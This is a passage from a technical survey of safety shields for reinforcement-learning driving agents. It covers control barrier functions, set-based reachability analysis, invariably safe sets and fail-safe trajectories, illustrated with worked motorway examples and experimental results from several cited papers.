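With $\gamma=3$, the limit is 7 m/s², more than the ego vehicle's engine can deliver, so the shield accepts any acceleration the agent proposes. With $\gamma=1$, the car has to brake at 3 m/s² or harder, although it still has 18.75 m to spare. Much of this braking requirement comes from the assumption about the leading vehicle. If the leading vehicle were known to hold its speed, the limit for $\gamma=1$ would be an acceleration of 2.3 m/s².

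In this scene, the condition limits acceleration to $a\le 8(\gamma h/v_r-1)$ at any speed and margin. At $h=0$ the limit is −8 m/s², which is full braking, for any $\gamma$. Full braking also satisfies the condition everywhere else in the safe set, so this $h$ is a control barrier function for a single leading vehicle with the same braking capability as the car behind it.

Under this formula, the ego vehicle may hold its speed as long as $h$ is at least $v_r/\gamma$, and the shield intervenes below that. At 30 m/s, the threshold is 30 m for $\gamma=1$ and 10 m for $\gamma=3$. If the leading vehicle stays at 20 m/s, a shield with $\gamma=3$ lets the ego vehicle hold 30 m/s for another 0.9 seconds and then makes it brake, gently at first. A shield that waited until $h$ reached zero would allow 1.9 seconds but then have to brake fully. When both cars drive at the same speed, $h$ equals the gap,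 so the minimum time gap at which the ego vehicle can hold its speed is $1/\gamma$ seconds. That is one second for $\gamma=1$ and a third of a second for $\gamma=3$.

### Wang's shield for motorway driving

Control engineers used barrier functions for cruise control and lane keeping before anyone used them to shield a learning driver. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2019, using an inverted pendulum and a simple car-following task. In the car-following task, the other vehicles' accelerations were known apart from some random noise. The researchers took the safe set as given, and it had only one constraint.

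A shield for motorway driving must enforce many constraints at once. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) presents a shield with five types of constraint, built for an agent that directly sets the car's turning rate and acceleration 25 times a second.

- **The car ahead.** The margin is the same as in the motorway scene, the gap minus the safe distance. Wang also assumes equal brakes and no reaction time.
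- **The car behind.** The shield keeps a safe distance here as well whenever it can. Traffic law does not ask this of the car in front, so Wang treats it as an extra and lets the shield give it up first.
- **Lane and road edges.** If the gaps in the next lane exceed the safe distance, the ego vehicle may not cross the edge of the road. Otherwise it may not cross the edge of its own lane. The rule about when a lane change is legal thus becomes a choice of which line to guard.
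- **Speed.** One margin is the speed limit minus the current speed, and another is the speed itself, because the car may not reverse. With $\gamma=3$, a car 1 m/s below the limit may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s².
- **Grip.** Braking and cornering share the tyres' grip, so their combined acceleration has to stay inside a circle. If the tyres can manage 8 m/s² in total, a car that brakes at 6 has 5.3 left for turning. A circle is not a linear constraint, so Wang replaces it with 16 straight segments that lie inside it.

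Wang adds a further constraint for cars that merge illegally from the side. For a car ahead, the worst case is maximum braking, because harder braking is always more dangerous. Sideways movements are harder to rank by danger. Wang assumes that the merging car points towards the ego vehicle at its maximum angle and neither brakes nor accelerates, and concedes that the resulting bound "is not formally correct". The shield still guarantees legal safety, because this constraint applies only to drivers who are already breaking the rules, but its protection against those drivers is a reasonable precaution that hasn't been proven.

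### When the action takes effect too late

The obvious barrier condition for keeping a car in its lane does not constrain steering, a problem that does not arise for braking in the motorway scene. Let $y$ be the car's distance from the edge of its lane and $w$ the speed at which it drifts towards that edge. The margin $h_0=y$ has rate of change $-w$, which does not contain the steering action because steering affects $y$ only by changing $w$.

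A *high-order barrier function* solves this in two stages. It defines a second margin,

$$h_1=\dot h_0+\gamma h_0=\gamma y-w ,$$

and applies the barrier condition to $h_1$, whose rate of change does contain the steering. Keeping $h_1$ non-negative limits the drift speed to $\gamma y$, which is the barrier condition for $h_0$. The car therefore stays in its lane, provided that both margins are non-negative at the start.

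The sideways acceleration $a_y$ towards the edge must satisfy $a_y\le\gamma^2y-2\gamma w$, where $y$ is the distance to the edge and $w$ is the drift speed towards it. With $\gamma=3$ and a drift of 1 m/s, an agent one metre from the edge may accelerate towards it at up to 3 m/s². At half a metre, the agent must accelerate away from the edge at 1.5 m/s² or more, which at 30 m/s means turning by at least about 3 degrees per second.

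In *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter from Ford's research department, Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022) express the same idea as $\ddot h+l_1\dot h+l_0h\ge0$. They choose $l_0$ and $l_1$ so that $s^2+l_1s+l_0$ has negative real roots, because with complex roots the margin could swing below zero before settling. Wang's two stages correspond to $l_1=2\gamma$ and $l_0=\gamma^2$.

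### Choosing γ for a computer that acts in steps

The proof of the barrier condition assumes continuous time, but a shield updates the action only at intervals. If the margin $h$ changes at a constant rate $\dot h$ during an interval $\Delta t$, it ends at $h+\dot h\,\Delta t$. Under the barrier condition, this is at least $(1-\gamma\Delta t)h$, so Wang requires $\gamma\le1/\Delta t$ to keep that lower bound from becoming negative. With steps of 0.04 seconds, $\gamma$ can be at most 25, and Wang uses 3 inside the safe set.

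The margin shrinks faster as the step goes on, however, because an accelerating ego vehicle closes the gap more quickly and needs a longer stopping distance. Suppose the shield decides every 0.4 seconds, so that the bound on $\gamma$ is 2.5. In the motorway scene, $\gamma=2.5$ permits an acceleration of 4.5 m/s², and the calculation predicts a margin of zero at the end of the step. If the ego vehicle accelerates at that rate while the leading vehicle brakes fully, the true margin is −0.56 m, which is outside the safe set. With steps of 0.04 seconds, the same error is about half a centimetre. Wang acknowledges the assumption of a constant rate and suggests reachability analysis for a more precise bound. Unlike the weakness about merging cars, this one also affects traffic in which everybody obeys the rules.

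Outside the safe set, the effect of $\gamma$ reverses, and a larger value makes the condition stricter because it requires a faster return. Wang sets $\gamma=1/\Delta t$ there, which requires the car to return within a single step.

### When no action satisfies every constraint

With several constraints, the quadratic program can be infeasible. Suppose the motorway scene also has a tailgater 10 m behind the ego vehicle, travelling at 30 m/s. With $\gamma=1$, the front condition requires the ego vehicle to brake at 3 m/s² or harder, but the rear condition allows braking at no more than 2.7 m/s² if the tailgater holds its speed. No acceleration satisfies both, although neither car is in immediate danger. With $\gamma=3$, the two conditions are compatible, because the front condition allows acceleration up to 7 m/s² and the rear condition allows braking up to 8 m/s².

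Wang's shield handles an infeasible program in two stages. It first replaces the safe-distance requirement for the car behind with a requirement that the two cars not touch. This weaker requirement needs a high-order barrier. In the example, it allows braking up to 10 m/s², so the ego vehicle can brake for the car ahead.

Then the shield relaxes $\gamma$ itself. Wang observed that in all cases the constraints responsible were those with $h\le0$, for which the large default value demands an immediate return. Suppose a car cuts in so closely that the margin drops to −2 m while the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s. With $\gamma=25$, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 21 m/s², far beyond what its tyres can do. The relaxed program treats $\gamma$ as a second unknown and penalizes its distance from $1/\Delta t$:

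$$\min_{u,\,y}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{RL}}\rVert^2+\tfrac12y^2,\qquad y=\tfrac1{\Delta t}-\gamma\le\tfrac1{\Delta t}.$$

Here $y$ is the shortfall of $\gamma$, not a distance. In the cut-in example, the only feasible solution is $\gamma=0$ with full braking. This stops the deficit from growing even if the car that cut in also brakes fully. If that car holds 20 m/s, the deficit shrinks at about 20 m per second and the shielded car returns to the safe set after a tenth of a second.

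### Braking, steering and the meaning of "nearest"

When an agent controls both steering and acceleration, the nearest permitted action depends on how the shield measures distance between actions. An unweighted sum of squares combines acceleration in m/s² with steering rate in rad/s, so the relative weight of braking and steering in a correction depends only on the choice of units. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) sets the weights so that a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration is penalised as much as a change of 0.32 rad/s in steering rate.

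Nageshrao and colleagues prefer to decide from the situation. They had begun with hand-written rules for a lane-changing agent and found them brittle, because engineers write such rules with particular collisions in mind and traffic produces others. Their barrier shield keeps separate margins for the distance along the road and the distance across it. To choose between them, it compares the distance the car needs to brake behind an obstacle with the distance it needs to steer around it:

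$$d_b=\frac{v_R^2}{2b},\qquad d_s=v_R\sqrt{\frac{2\,y_{\min}}{a_{y,\max}}} ,$$

where $v_R$ is the closing speed, $b$ the maximum deceleration, $y_{\min}$ the sideways clearance the car must gain and $a_{y,\max}$ its maximum sideways acceleration. With 8 m/s² of braking, 2 m of clearance and 4 m/s² sideways (illustrative values), the two distances are equal at a closing speed of 16 m/s. Below that, braking takes less room, and above it, steering does. For some combinations of distance and speed the shield does both. The comparison uses the current closing speed, so it says nothing about an obstacle that starts to brake.

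Neither approach considers how a correction affects the agent's future reward. In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) propose measuring the distance between the proposed and corrected actions using the Q-value, the agent's estimate of future reward. If the Q-value drops steeply when the steering changes and gently when the braking changes, the shield should correct mostly by braking. Suppose a constraint requires the corrections to braking and steering to add up to 4 units. The plain program changes each by 2. If steering changes are weighted three times as heavily as braking changes, the weighted program changes the braking by 3 and the steering by 1. The choice of program doesn't affect safety, because both pick from the same permitted actions. Lin and Xu prove that the weighted program finds the best safe action when the Q-value is a quadratic function of the action, and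 they bound the loss when it is nearly quadratic. A trained network's Q-value may not be quadratic, so they add training terms that push it towards that shape. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, but not yet in traffic.

### Barriers that always leave a way out

The most serious difficulty is finding a valid $h$. Many intuitive margins are only candidates. Nageshrao and colleagues, for example, define $h$ as the distance to the car ahead minus a time gap multiplied by the ego vehicle's speed. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, this is the same as the 1.5-second rule, and adding the barrier condition does not fix the rule. At $h=0$ behind a car moving at a steady 5 m/s, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s would have to brake at 16.7 m/s² to meet that condition, twice what the brakes can deliver.

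The plain distance between two cars is an even worse barrier function. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 10 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds, and the shield's condition lets the distance shrink by 20% per step. The car covers 1 m per step, so the condition doesn't require braking until the distance is down to 5 m, but the car needs 8.3 m to stop. The shield therefore reaches a state in which no action satisfies the condition, even though every earlier action did. A shield has *recursive feasibility* if taking a permitted action always leaves at least one permitted action at the next step.

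Xu and colleagues obtain this property by looking ahead until everybody has stopped. At each step, their shield simulates every vehicle braking as hard as it can to a standstill while steering along the middle of its lane. It records $B$, the smallest clearance that occurs anywhere in this simulation, and permits an action only if

$$B_{\text{next}}\ge(1-\lambda)B_{\text{now}},\qquad 0<\lambda\le1 .$$

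If $B$ is non-negative now and all vehicles brake, then one step later they are one step further along their simulated courses. The smallest clearance on the rest of a course is at least the smallest on the whole course, so $B$ does not fall. Braking therefore satisfies the condition for all the constraints at once, which rules out conflicts like the one with the tailgater. From 50 km/h, with brakes of 6 m/s², the simulation needs at most 26 steps of 0.1 seconds.

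However, the constraints are no longer linear in the action, so the shield solves a linear approximation and checks the answer against the exact constraints. If the answer violates them, the shield repairs it up to three times and brakes if that fails. Each vehicle computes only its own action, so two nearby vehicles must divide the permitted loss of clearance between them. The vehicle approaching the other gets the larger share.

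Xu and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection. They stopped training ten policies early, so that the policies drove fast and crashed often, and ran each shield 60 times for one simulated minute each time.

| Shield | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks to braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
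| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best one-step shield from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Barrier with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Braking instead of every rejected action | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' shield | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step shield followed a step where the program was infeasible. The look-ahead mattered more than precise geometry. A version with exact vehicle shapes and a one-step condition crashed, while a version with the long look-ahead and simplified shapes did not. Replacing each rejected action with full braking was as safe as projection but led to braking about 20 times as often.

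All of this depends on every vehicle running the shield and broadcasting its state and route without delay. A human driver might not brake along the middle of the lane as the simulation assumes. The proof also covers only the moments when the shield makes a decision, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between decisions. The barrier has no right-of-way rule either. When Xu and colleagues had shielded policies drive the routes of 1,264 vehicles recorded on a German roundabout, there were no collisions, but the policies had a 50% chance of pulling out in front of a circulating car 1.4 seconds away. Human drivers had a 50% chance of pulling out when the car was 3.9 seconds away.

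### When the permitted actions fall into two groups

Cheng and colleagues derived their condition in continuous time, but a condition can also be written for discrete steps from the start. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, require the margin after the next step to be at least $(1-\lambda)$ times the current margin. They mention an earlier aircraft simulation that used a continuous-time barrier and had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. Steps that short make it harder for an agent to learn.

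The discrete condition removes the error from the constant-rate assumption, but it can make the nearest permitted action hard to find. The position after a turn depends on sines and cosines of the steering angle, so the permitted actions may not form a single region with straight edges. In front of an obstacle, swerving left or right may be safe while every steering angle in between is not. A local solver can settle on the swerve farther from the proposed action, and an exhaustive search may take too long for a moving car.

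Squires and colleagues build their barrier from an evasive manoeuvre. The car brakes at a fixed rate and straightens until it is parallel to the road, and $h$ is the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. They combine such functions by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The car must respect the speed limit *and* stay on the road. It must also stay in the right lane behind the leading car there, *or* stay in the left lane behind that lane's leading car, *or* keep a safe distance from both cars, in which case it may change lanes. Joining two valid barriers with "and" does not always produce a valid barrier, because the same action has to satisfy both conditions.

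The evasive manoeuvre also supplies an action that is certain to be safe, so the shield does not need to find the exact safe action nearest to the agent's proposal. Squires and colleagues compare three substitutes. The simplest is the evasive manoeuvre itself. The second tests points on a straight line between the manoeuvre and the proposal, and uses the safe point closest to the proposal. The most elaborate trains a neural network to predict the nearest safe action, and adds searches along lines because the network's output is sometimes unsafe.

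Squires and colleagues trained agents with each of these for 5 million steps, repeated five times, on a simulated two-lane road where the agents aimed to pass slower cars while driving close to 70 miles per hour. None of the shielded agents violated a safety limit, but every unshielded method did, including four designed to reduce violations. The network earned the most reward of the three. The plain evasive manoeuvre still matched the best unshielded agent, and a round of training with it took 26 seconds instead of 77. In a second test with a simulated aircraft, all three did about equally well. They suspect that the agent learns to avoid the abrupt override, so the quality of the override matters less.

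The experiment included no traffic behind the ego vehicle, and the proof assumes that the cars ahead never leave their lanes. A lane change on a real motorway depends mainly on traffic approaching from behind, so the barrier would need further terms before anyone could use it there.

Xu and colleagues note that no general method produces a valid barrier for a vehicle with limited braking and steering. Researchers have trained neural networks to represent barriers, in one case for more than a thousand agents at once, but have not verified them. A barrier built from a manoeuvre is provably valid, but its safe set includes only the states that the manoeuvre can keep safe. If the gap in the motorway scene were 30 m, a barrier based on braking would class the state as unsafe, even with an empty lane to the left. The maximum of two valid barriers is also valid, so a designer can enlarge the safe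 set by adding a swerve as a second manoeuvre and using the larger of the two margins.

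## Set-based reachability shields

A set-based reachability shield recomputes what is safe in every planning cycle, based on the road users present, whereas engineers design a barrier function in advance for particular constraints, such as a car ahead or a lane edge. The shield computes every position that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds. It approves a plan only if the plan avoids all those positions and ends in a state from which the ego vehicle can remain safe.

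Krasowski explains that verifying a driving policy before the car drives is infeasible because engineers would have to identify every traffic situation that could occur, check the policy in all of them, and start again after every policy update. A shield that checks plans during the drive has to consider only the current situation and plan, so it doesn't matter how often the policy changes.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) built such a check for existing motion planners in urban traffic. The check guarantees legal safety. Wang and Althoff turned the approach into a shield for their learning agent, which makes a new two-second plan every 0.4 seconds. The shield divides each plan into 50 steps.

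### Every position the other cars could occupy

The calculation starts with a *set-based prediction*, which covers every position another road user could reach instead of only the most likely path. Wang and Althoff compute this prediction from three simple models.

The first model treats a vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 8 m/s², the leading vehicle in the motorway scene can be up to $\tfrac12\cdot 8\,t^2=4t^2$ metres from where its present velocity would take it after $t$ seconds. That is 0.64 m after 0.4 seconds and 16 m after two seconds. Its rear bumper is now 50 m ahead of the ego vehicle, and after two seconds it will be between 74 m and 106 m from the ego vehicle's present position. But the model also allows the vehicle to move 16 m sideways, which is more than four lane widths.

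The second model removes most of these sideways positions. It keeps the vehicle in the lanes it may use, forbids reversing, and limits its speed and engine power. The third uses the rule that certain vehicles, such as a car following the ego vehicle, must keep a safe distance from it. The shield can therefore remove the area that such a car may not enter. The predicted occupancy at step $k$ is

$$\mathcal O_k=\mathcal O_{\text{acc},k}\cap\mathcal O_{\text{lane},k}\cap\mathcal O_{\text{safe},k}^{\,\complement},$$

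where the last term contains everything outside the forbidden area. Each model allows every lawful movement as well as some impossible ones. A lawful movement therefore survives the intersection, while many of the impossible ones drop out.

The sets also cover the time between steps. The ego vehicle travels 1.2 m in each 0.04-second step, so checking for collisions only at the steps themselves could miss one in between.

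If a driver breaks an assumed rule, the shield changes its prediction for that vehicle. It adjusts the limits of the first two models or, if the driver is following too closely, stops using the third until the violation ends. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, also predict the movements of road users who might be hidden from the car's sensors.

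### Where the ego vehicle could go

The shield next computes the ego vehicle's own *reachable set*, which contains every state the car could get to without hitting anything. It uses a simplified car that can accelerate along and across the road independently. If $\mathcal R_k$ is the reachable set at step $k$, the next one is

$$\mathcal R_{k+1}=\{\,f(x,u)\ :\ x\in\mathcal R_k,\ u\in\mathcal U,\ \mathrm{occ}(f(x,u))\cap\mathcal O_{k+1}=\emptyset\,\}.$$

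Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows when the car applies action $u$ in state $x$, $\mathcal U$ contains the actions it can carry out, and $\mathrm{occ}$ gives the area the car's body covers. The shield computes the results of all actions from all states in the set at once and discards those that overlap with another vehicle's predicted occupancy. It treats the road edges as stationary obstacles, so it also discards states off the road. The first set, $\mathcal R_0$, is slightly larger than a single state, to allow for measurement errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s in each direction.

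Suppose the ego vehicle in the motorway scene can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s². After two seconds, its front bumper is between 44 m and 68 m ahead of its present position. The leading vehicle's rear is at 74 m or farther, so none of these positions causes a collision. A shield that checked nothing else would accept even full acceleration.

If the ego vehicle holds 30 m/s for two seconds while the leading vehicle brakes fully, it ends up 14 m behind a car moving at 4 m/s. It needs a gap of 55.25 m at that point to avoid a collision, so the two cars will collide shortly afterwards.

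### The invariably safe set

The plan must therefore end in the *invariably safe set*, the set of all states from which the ego vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. Computing the whole set would take too long, so Wang and Althoff use a smaller one that they can calculate directly. It contains the states in which the ego vehicle can still stop behind the car ahead if that car brakes as hard as possible.

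For each lane, the shield sorts the vehicles by position and looks at the space between each neighbouring pair. A state with position $s$ and speed $v$ belongs to the set if

$$s_{\text{rear}}^{\max}+\Delta_{\text{rear}}(v)\ \le\ s\ \le\ s_{\text{front}}^{\min}-\Delta_{\text{front}}(v).$$

Here $s_{\text{front}}^{\min}$ is the nearest position the front car could have by then, $s_{\text{rear}}^{\max}$ is the farthest position the rear car could have, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the safe distances. The shield leaves out the left-hand condition in the space the ego vehicle already occupies, because the driver behind is responsible for that distance. A car between two lanes must satisfy the conditions for both.

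Bends make the safe distance longer because cornering uses some of the tyres' grip. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a straight road can brake at only about 6.6 m/s² when it takes a bend of 200 m radius at 30 m/s, so its stopping distance rises from 56 m to 68 m. At the end of the plan, the car must also be parallel to the lane and steering straight along it, because the formula assumes it can brake along the lane from there.

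The condition for the car ahead suits a quadratic program. In the motorway scene after two seconds, it is $s+v^2/16\le75$, and the states that satisfy it form a *convex* region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside. The condition for the car behind has the opposite sign, and the edge of its region curves inwards, so the region is not convex. Wang and Althoff replace that curved edge with a straight line that lies entirely inside the permitted region. In the highD scenarios, the reduced region keeps 91.6% of the area on average.

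They also leave out states from which the car could stay safe only by swerving into another lane. They do this because the set of states that are safe by swerving was, on average, smaller than the set that is safe by braking, and because predicting the other vehicles for longer would take more time. But the sizes of the two sets don't show how much they overlap. Even a small set could add useful states at high speed, where swerving takes less room than braking.

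### From driving corridors to a quadratic program

The collision-free region around a car usually has holes. If a slow lorry occupies the middle lane of three, the ego vehicle can pass on the left, pass on the right or stay behind. A solver that must find the nearest safe plan in this region has the same difficulty that Squires and colleagues faced when swerving left or right was safe but steering straight ahead was not.

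Before optimizing, Wang and Althoff separate the car's options by dividing the reachable positions at each step into rectangles and recording which rectangles the car can reach from each one in the next step. A *driving corridor* is a connected sequence of such areas that ends in the invariably safe set. The shield first tries the corridor that ends closest to where the agent's plan would take the car, such as the left lane. If it finds no safe plan in that corridor, it tries the next closest.

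Within a corridor, the shield looks for the plan closest to the agent's by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{f-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{f-1}\lVert u_k-u_{\text{RL},k}\rVert^2 ,$$

subject to the car's physical limits, the edges of the corridor at every step and the invariably safe set at the last step $f$. It solves this first for motion along the road and then for motion across it. The order matters because the effect of steering depends on speed, and a program with both unknown would contain products of unknowns. Once the speed at each step is fixed, sideways motion is linear in the steering action, and the shield also knows how much grip braking leaves for turning.

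Planning in this order can miss safe plans. In 1.13% of the test scenarios, the shield found a safe plan along the road at the start but no steering to go with it. Wang and Althoff point out that a different plan along the road might have worked.

In the random-action runs mentioned earlier, the ego vehicle caused no collisions. It reached its goal in 23.79% of the scenarios and ran out of time in 47.09%.

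### Which sets must be too large and which too small

None of these sets is exact, so their errors should make the shield reject safe plans rather than accept dangerous ones. The shield therefore *over-approximates* the positions of other vehicles, so the computed set contains every position they could reach and some they could not. If the set left out a position that the leading vehicle could reach, the shield might send the ego vehicle there.

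The invariably safe set must be an *under-approximation*, which leaves out some safe states but includes no dangerous ones. If the set were too large, the shield could accept as safe a plan that ends in a dangerous state, such as the one 14 m behind the braking car.

The ego vehicle's reachable set may also be too large, for a different reason. Wang and Althoff compute it with a simplified car model that can brake and swerve fully at the same time, which a real car can't do. They use the set only to find corridors, so a corridor may include places the real car can't reach. The quadratic program then uses a more realistic vehicle model and finds no plan that goes there. The extra area adds some computation but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

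The physical limits assumed in the prediction also need to be chosen carefully. A real driver can leave the predicted set if the assumed maximum acceleration is too low, but if it is too high, the predicted sets soon cover most of the road and leave the ego vehicle almost nowhere to go.

### How an old plan keeps the car safe

Even when the car is in a safe state, the shield may fail to find a new plan because the solver runs out of time or the simplified sets exclude every plan that exists. The shield therefore always keeps a *fail-safe trajectory*, a checked course that ends in an invariably safe state. If a cycle produces no new fail-safe trajectory, the car continues along the old one.

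The old trajectory remains valid after the traffic has moved because the shield's prediction covered every lawful movement over the following two seconds. After 0.4 seconds, the car still has 1.6 seconds of checked driving ahead, after which it can brake to a standstill behind the car in front. By induction, a car that starts with one fail-safe trajectory always has one, even if the shield doesn't find a new one at every step.

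A shield can also use this idea to accept only the first part of the agent's plan. Suppose the agent in the motorway scene plans to hold 30 m/s for two seconds. With the safe distance included, the full plan needs 60 + 55.25 = 115.25 m. The leading vehicle's rear could be at 74 m by then, so the shield rejects the full plan.

It then considers holding 30 m/s for only 0.4 seconds, until the next decision, and braking fully from there. After two seconds, the ego vehicle has travelled 49.76 m and slowed to 17.2 m/s. Its safe distance is

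$$\frac{17.2^2}{16}-\frac{4^2}{16}=17.49\ \text{m},$$

which makes 67.25 m in total. This is less than 74 m, so the shield accepts the plan and stores its braking part as the fail-safe trajectory.

In the next cycle, the shield repeats the check with the new gap. The table shows what happens if the leading vehicle in fact keeps driving at 20 m/s.

| Time | Gap | Room the plan needs | Room available if the leading vehicle brakes | Decision |
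|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 67.25 m | 74 m | hold speed |
| 0.4 s | 46 m | 67.25 m | 70 m | hold speed |
| 0.8 s | 42 m | 67.25 m | 66 m | plan rejected |

At 0.8 seconds, the shield can respond in two ways. If it follows the stored trajectory, the car brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, after which there is enough room for the agent to hold its reduced speed again. If the shield can adjust the acceleration instead, the car only needs to brake at about 0.8 m/s² until the next decision. Both responses are safe, but a passenger would notice the harder braking.

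However, projection does not always intervene more gently. Wang and Althoff's shield requires the agent's entire two-second plan to end in the invariably safe set. In a simplified version that compares accelerations, the safe plan nearest to holding 30 m/s starts braking immediately at just over 6 m/s², because the least-squares criterion spreads the correction over the full two seconds. Their actual optimization compares the second derivative of acceleration, so its numbers would differ. The agent can avoid this correction by learning to propose a plan that holds its speed for 0.4 seconds and then brakes. The shield would accept that plan unchanged, and the agent could replace the braking part in the next cycle.

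If the car reaches the end of its stored trajectory without a new plan, Wang and Althoff's shield switches to a simple emergency controller that brakes or accelerates fully, depending on which safe distance is at risk.

### Masking lane changes with predicted sets

An earlier shield from the same group masks manoeuvres instead of adjusting continuous plans. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) let the agent change lanes to the left or right, or stay in its lane. For each manoeuvre, a conventional planner generates many trajectories with different durations, final speeds and sideways offsets, and discards those the car can't follow. The shield compares the rest with the predicted occupancies.

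The shield also adds full braking to the end of each trajectory. It uses this braking only to test whether the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state, and the car never carries it out. Because of this test, the shield doesn't need the explicit safe set that a quadratic program needs. If the shield finds no safe trajectory for any manoeuvre, an adaptive cruise controller takes over. The controller's designers have proved that it keeps a safe distance indefinitely.

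Krasowski and colleagues found that the shielded agent drove more cautiously than human drivers, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free space. The lane change from the section on rule-based shields shows how this happens. The rule accepted a 15 m gap to the car ahead in the left lane, which was travelling at 28 m/s.

However, a lane change takes two seconds. If the car in the left lane brakes fully, its rear will by then be 55 m ahead of the ego vehicle's present position, while an ego vehicle that holds its speed would be at 60 m. To end in a safe state, the ego vehicle would have to brake at about 6.7 m/s² throughout the lane change. The rule assumes that the ego vehicle will react as soon as the other car brakes, whereas the set-based check requires the plan to be safe even if the ego vehicle carries it out without reacting. That requirement is sensible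 in this system because the agent is not allowed to abandon a lane change once it has started.

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff later extended manoeuvre masking to intersections in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*.

A fixed fallback such as cruise control is safe but ignores the agent's goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that tries to choose a better one. If the agent's policy could become unsafe within the next few steps, the shield copies the agent's Q-values for nearby states and simulates moves from there, correcting any that are unsafe. It updates the copied values with the simulated rewards and uses them to choose the next action. That action still has to pass the safety check, so a bad simulation can waste time but can't cause a safety violation.

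In the grid-world experiments, even a short look-ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. However, the argument that the values converge to the best safe ones requires static surroundings, so it doesn't apply to traffic, where other cars move. The method also needs a finite list of states, so using it to choose between continuous plans on a motorway would require considerable changes.

### Reachable sets prepared in advance

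*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does some of the work before the car drives, by computing reachable sets for a continuous family of short manoeuvres, each identified by a few parameters such as target speed. The sets also allow for uncertainty in the model of the robot, because the robot never follows a planned course perfectly.

During the drive, the agent chooses the parameters, and the shield checks the corresponding part of the stored set against the obstacles. If the choice is unsafe, the shield draws other parameters at random to look for a safe combination. If it finds none, the robot can finish the previous manoeuvre and stop, because each manoeuvre ends with the robot at a standstill. This standstill plays the same role as the invariably safe set.

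The family of manoeuvres limits what the shield can approve. In a test with a simulated quadrotor, every manoeuvre took 1.5 seconds to reach its chosen speed and another 1.5 seconds to stop. Suppose a car in the motorway scene also took 1.5 seconds to reach a speed $p$ and then braked at 8 m/s². To stop behind the leading vehicle, which could come to rest with its rear at 75 m, the car needs

$$1.5\cdot\frac{30+p}{2}+\frac{p^2}{16}\le75 ,$$

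so $p$ can be at most 23.6 m/s. The car has to start slowing down immediately, although a shield with a 0.4-second decision interval would let it hold 30 m/s. A larger family could include manoeuvres that brake sooner, but it would need more parameters, and random draws are less likely to find a safe combination when there are many of them.

### Projection with polynomial zonotopes

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random search with an optimization. The method computes one reachable set for all available actions, in a form that records which states each action can lead to. The shield can then work backwards from a dangerous region to the actions that might lead there.

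Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and applies one constant acceleration between −8 and +4 m/s² for 0.8 seconds. Write the acceleration as $-2+6\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between −1 and 1. If disturbances can shift the car by up to 0.1 m, its front bumper ends up at

$$23.36+1.92\,\alpha+0.1\,\beta\ \text{m},\qquad \alpha,\beta\in[-1,1].$$

The shield can choose $\alpha$ but must allow for every possible $\beta$. If another vehicle's predicted occupancy begins at 23 m, then $\alpha$ must be at most −0.24, which means braking at 3.4 m/s² or harder. If the agent selects holding its speed, the nearest safe action is braking at exactly 3.4 m/s².

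Expressions that are linear in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe a *zonotope*, a symmetrical shape with straight edges. With steering, the car's position also depends on products such as speed times steering angle. A *polynomial zonotope* adds such products and powers:

$$c+\sum_i\Big(\prod_k\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j h_j .$$

The vector $c$ is a fixed starting point, the vectors $g_i$ and $h_j$ give directions, and the exponents $E_{ki}$ determine how the action parameters combine. The resulting shape can be curved and non-convex, so it can follow the car's real motion more closely.

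To avoid an obstacle with several straight sides, the car has to stay beyond at least one of them. Kochdumper and colleagues represent this choice with binary variables, and the solver determines the side while searching for the nearest safe action. Wang and Althoff make this choice earlier, when they select a corridor. To speed up computation, Kochdumper and colleagues can replace the curved sets with larger, straight-edged ones, but the shield then rejects more safe actions.

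They compared their shield with Shao and colleagues' method by flying a simulated quadrotor through 100 tunnels with randomly placed obstacles. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the optimization, about 7% less than the 1.22 m/s with random sampling.

For the driving test, they trained an agent without a shield and then ran it in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios.

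| | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 10 | 1,907 |
| With the shield | 0 | 1,925 |
| With the shield, similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 |

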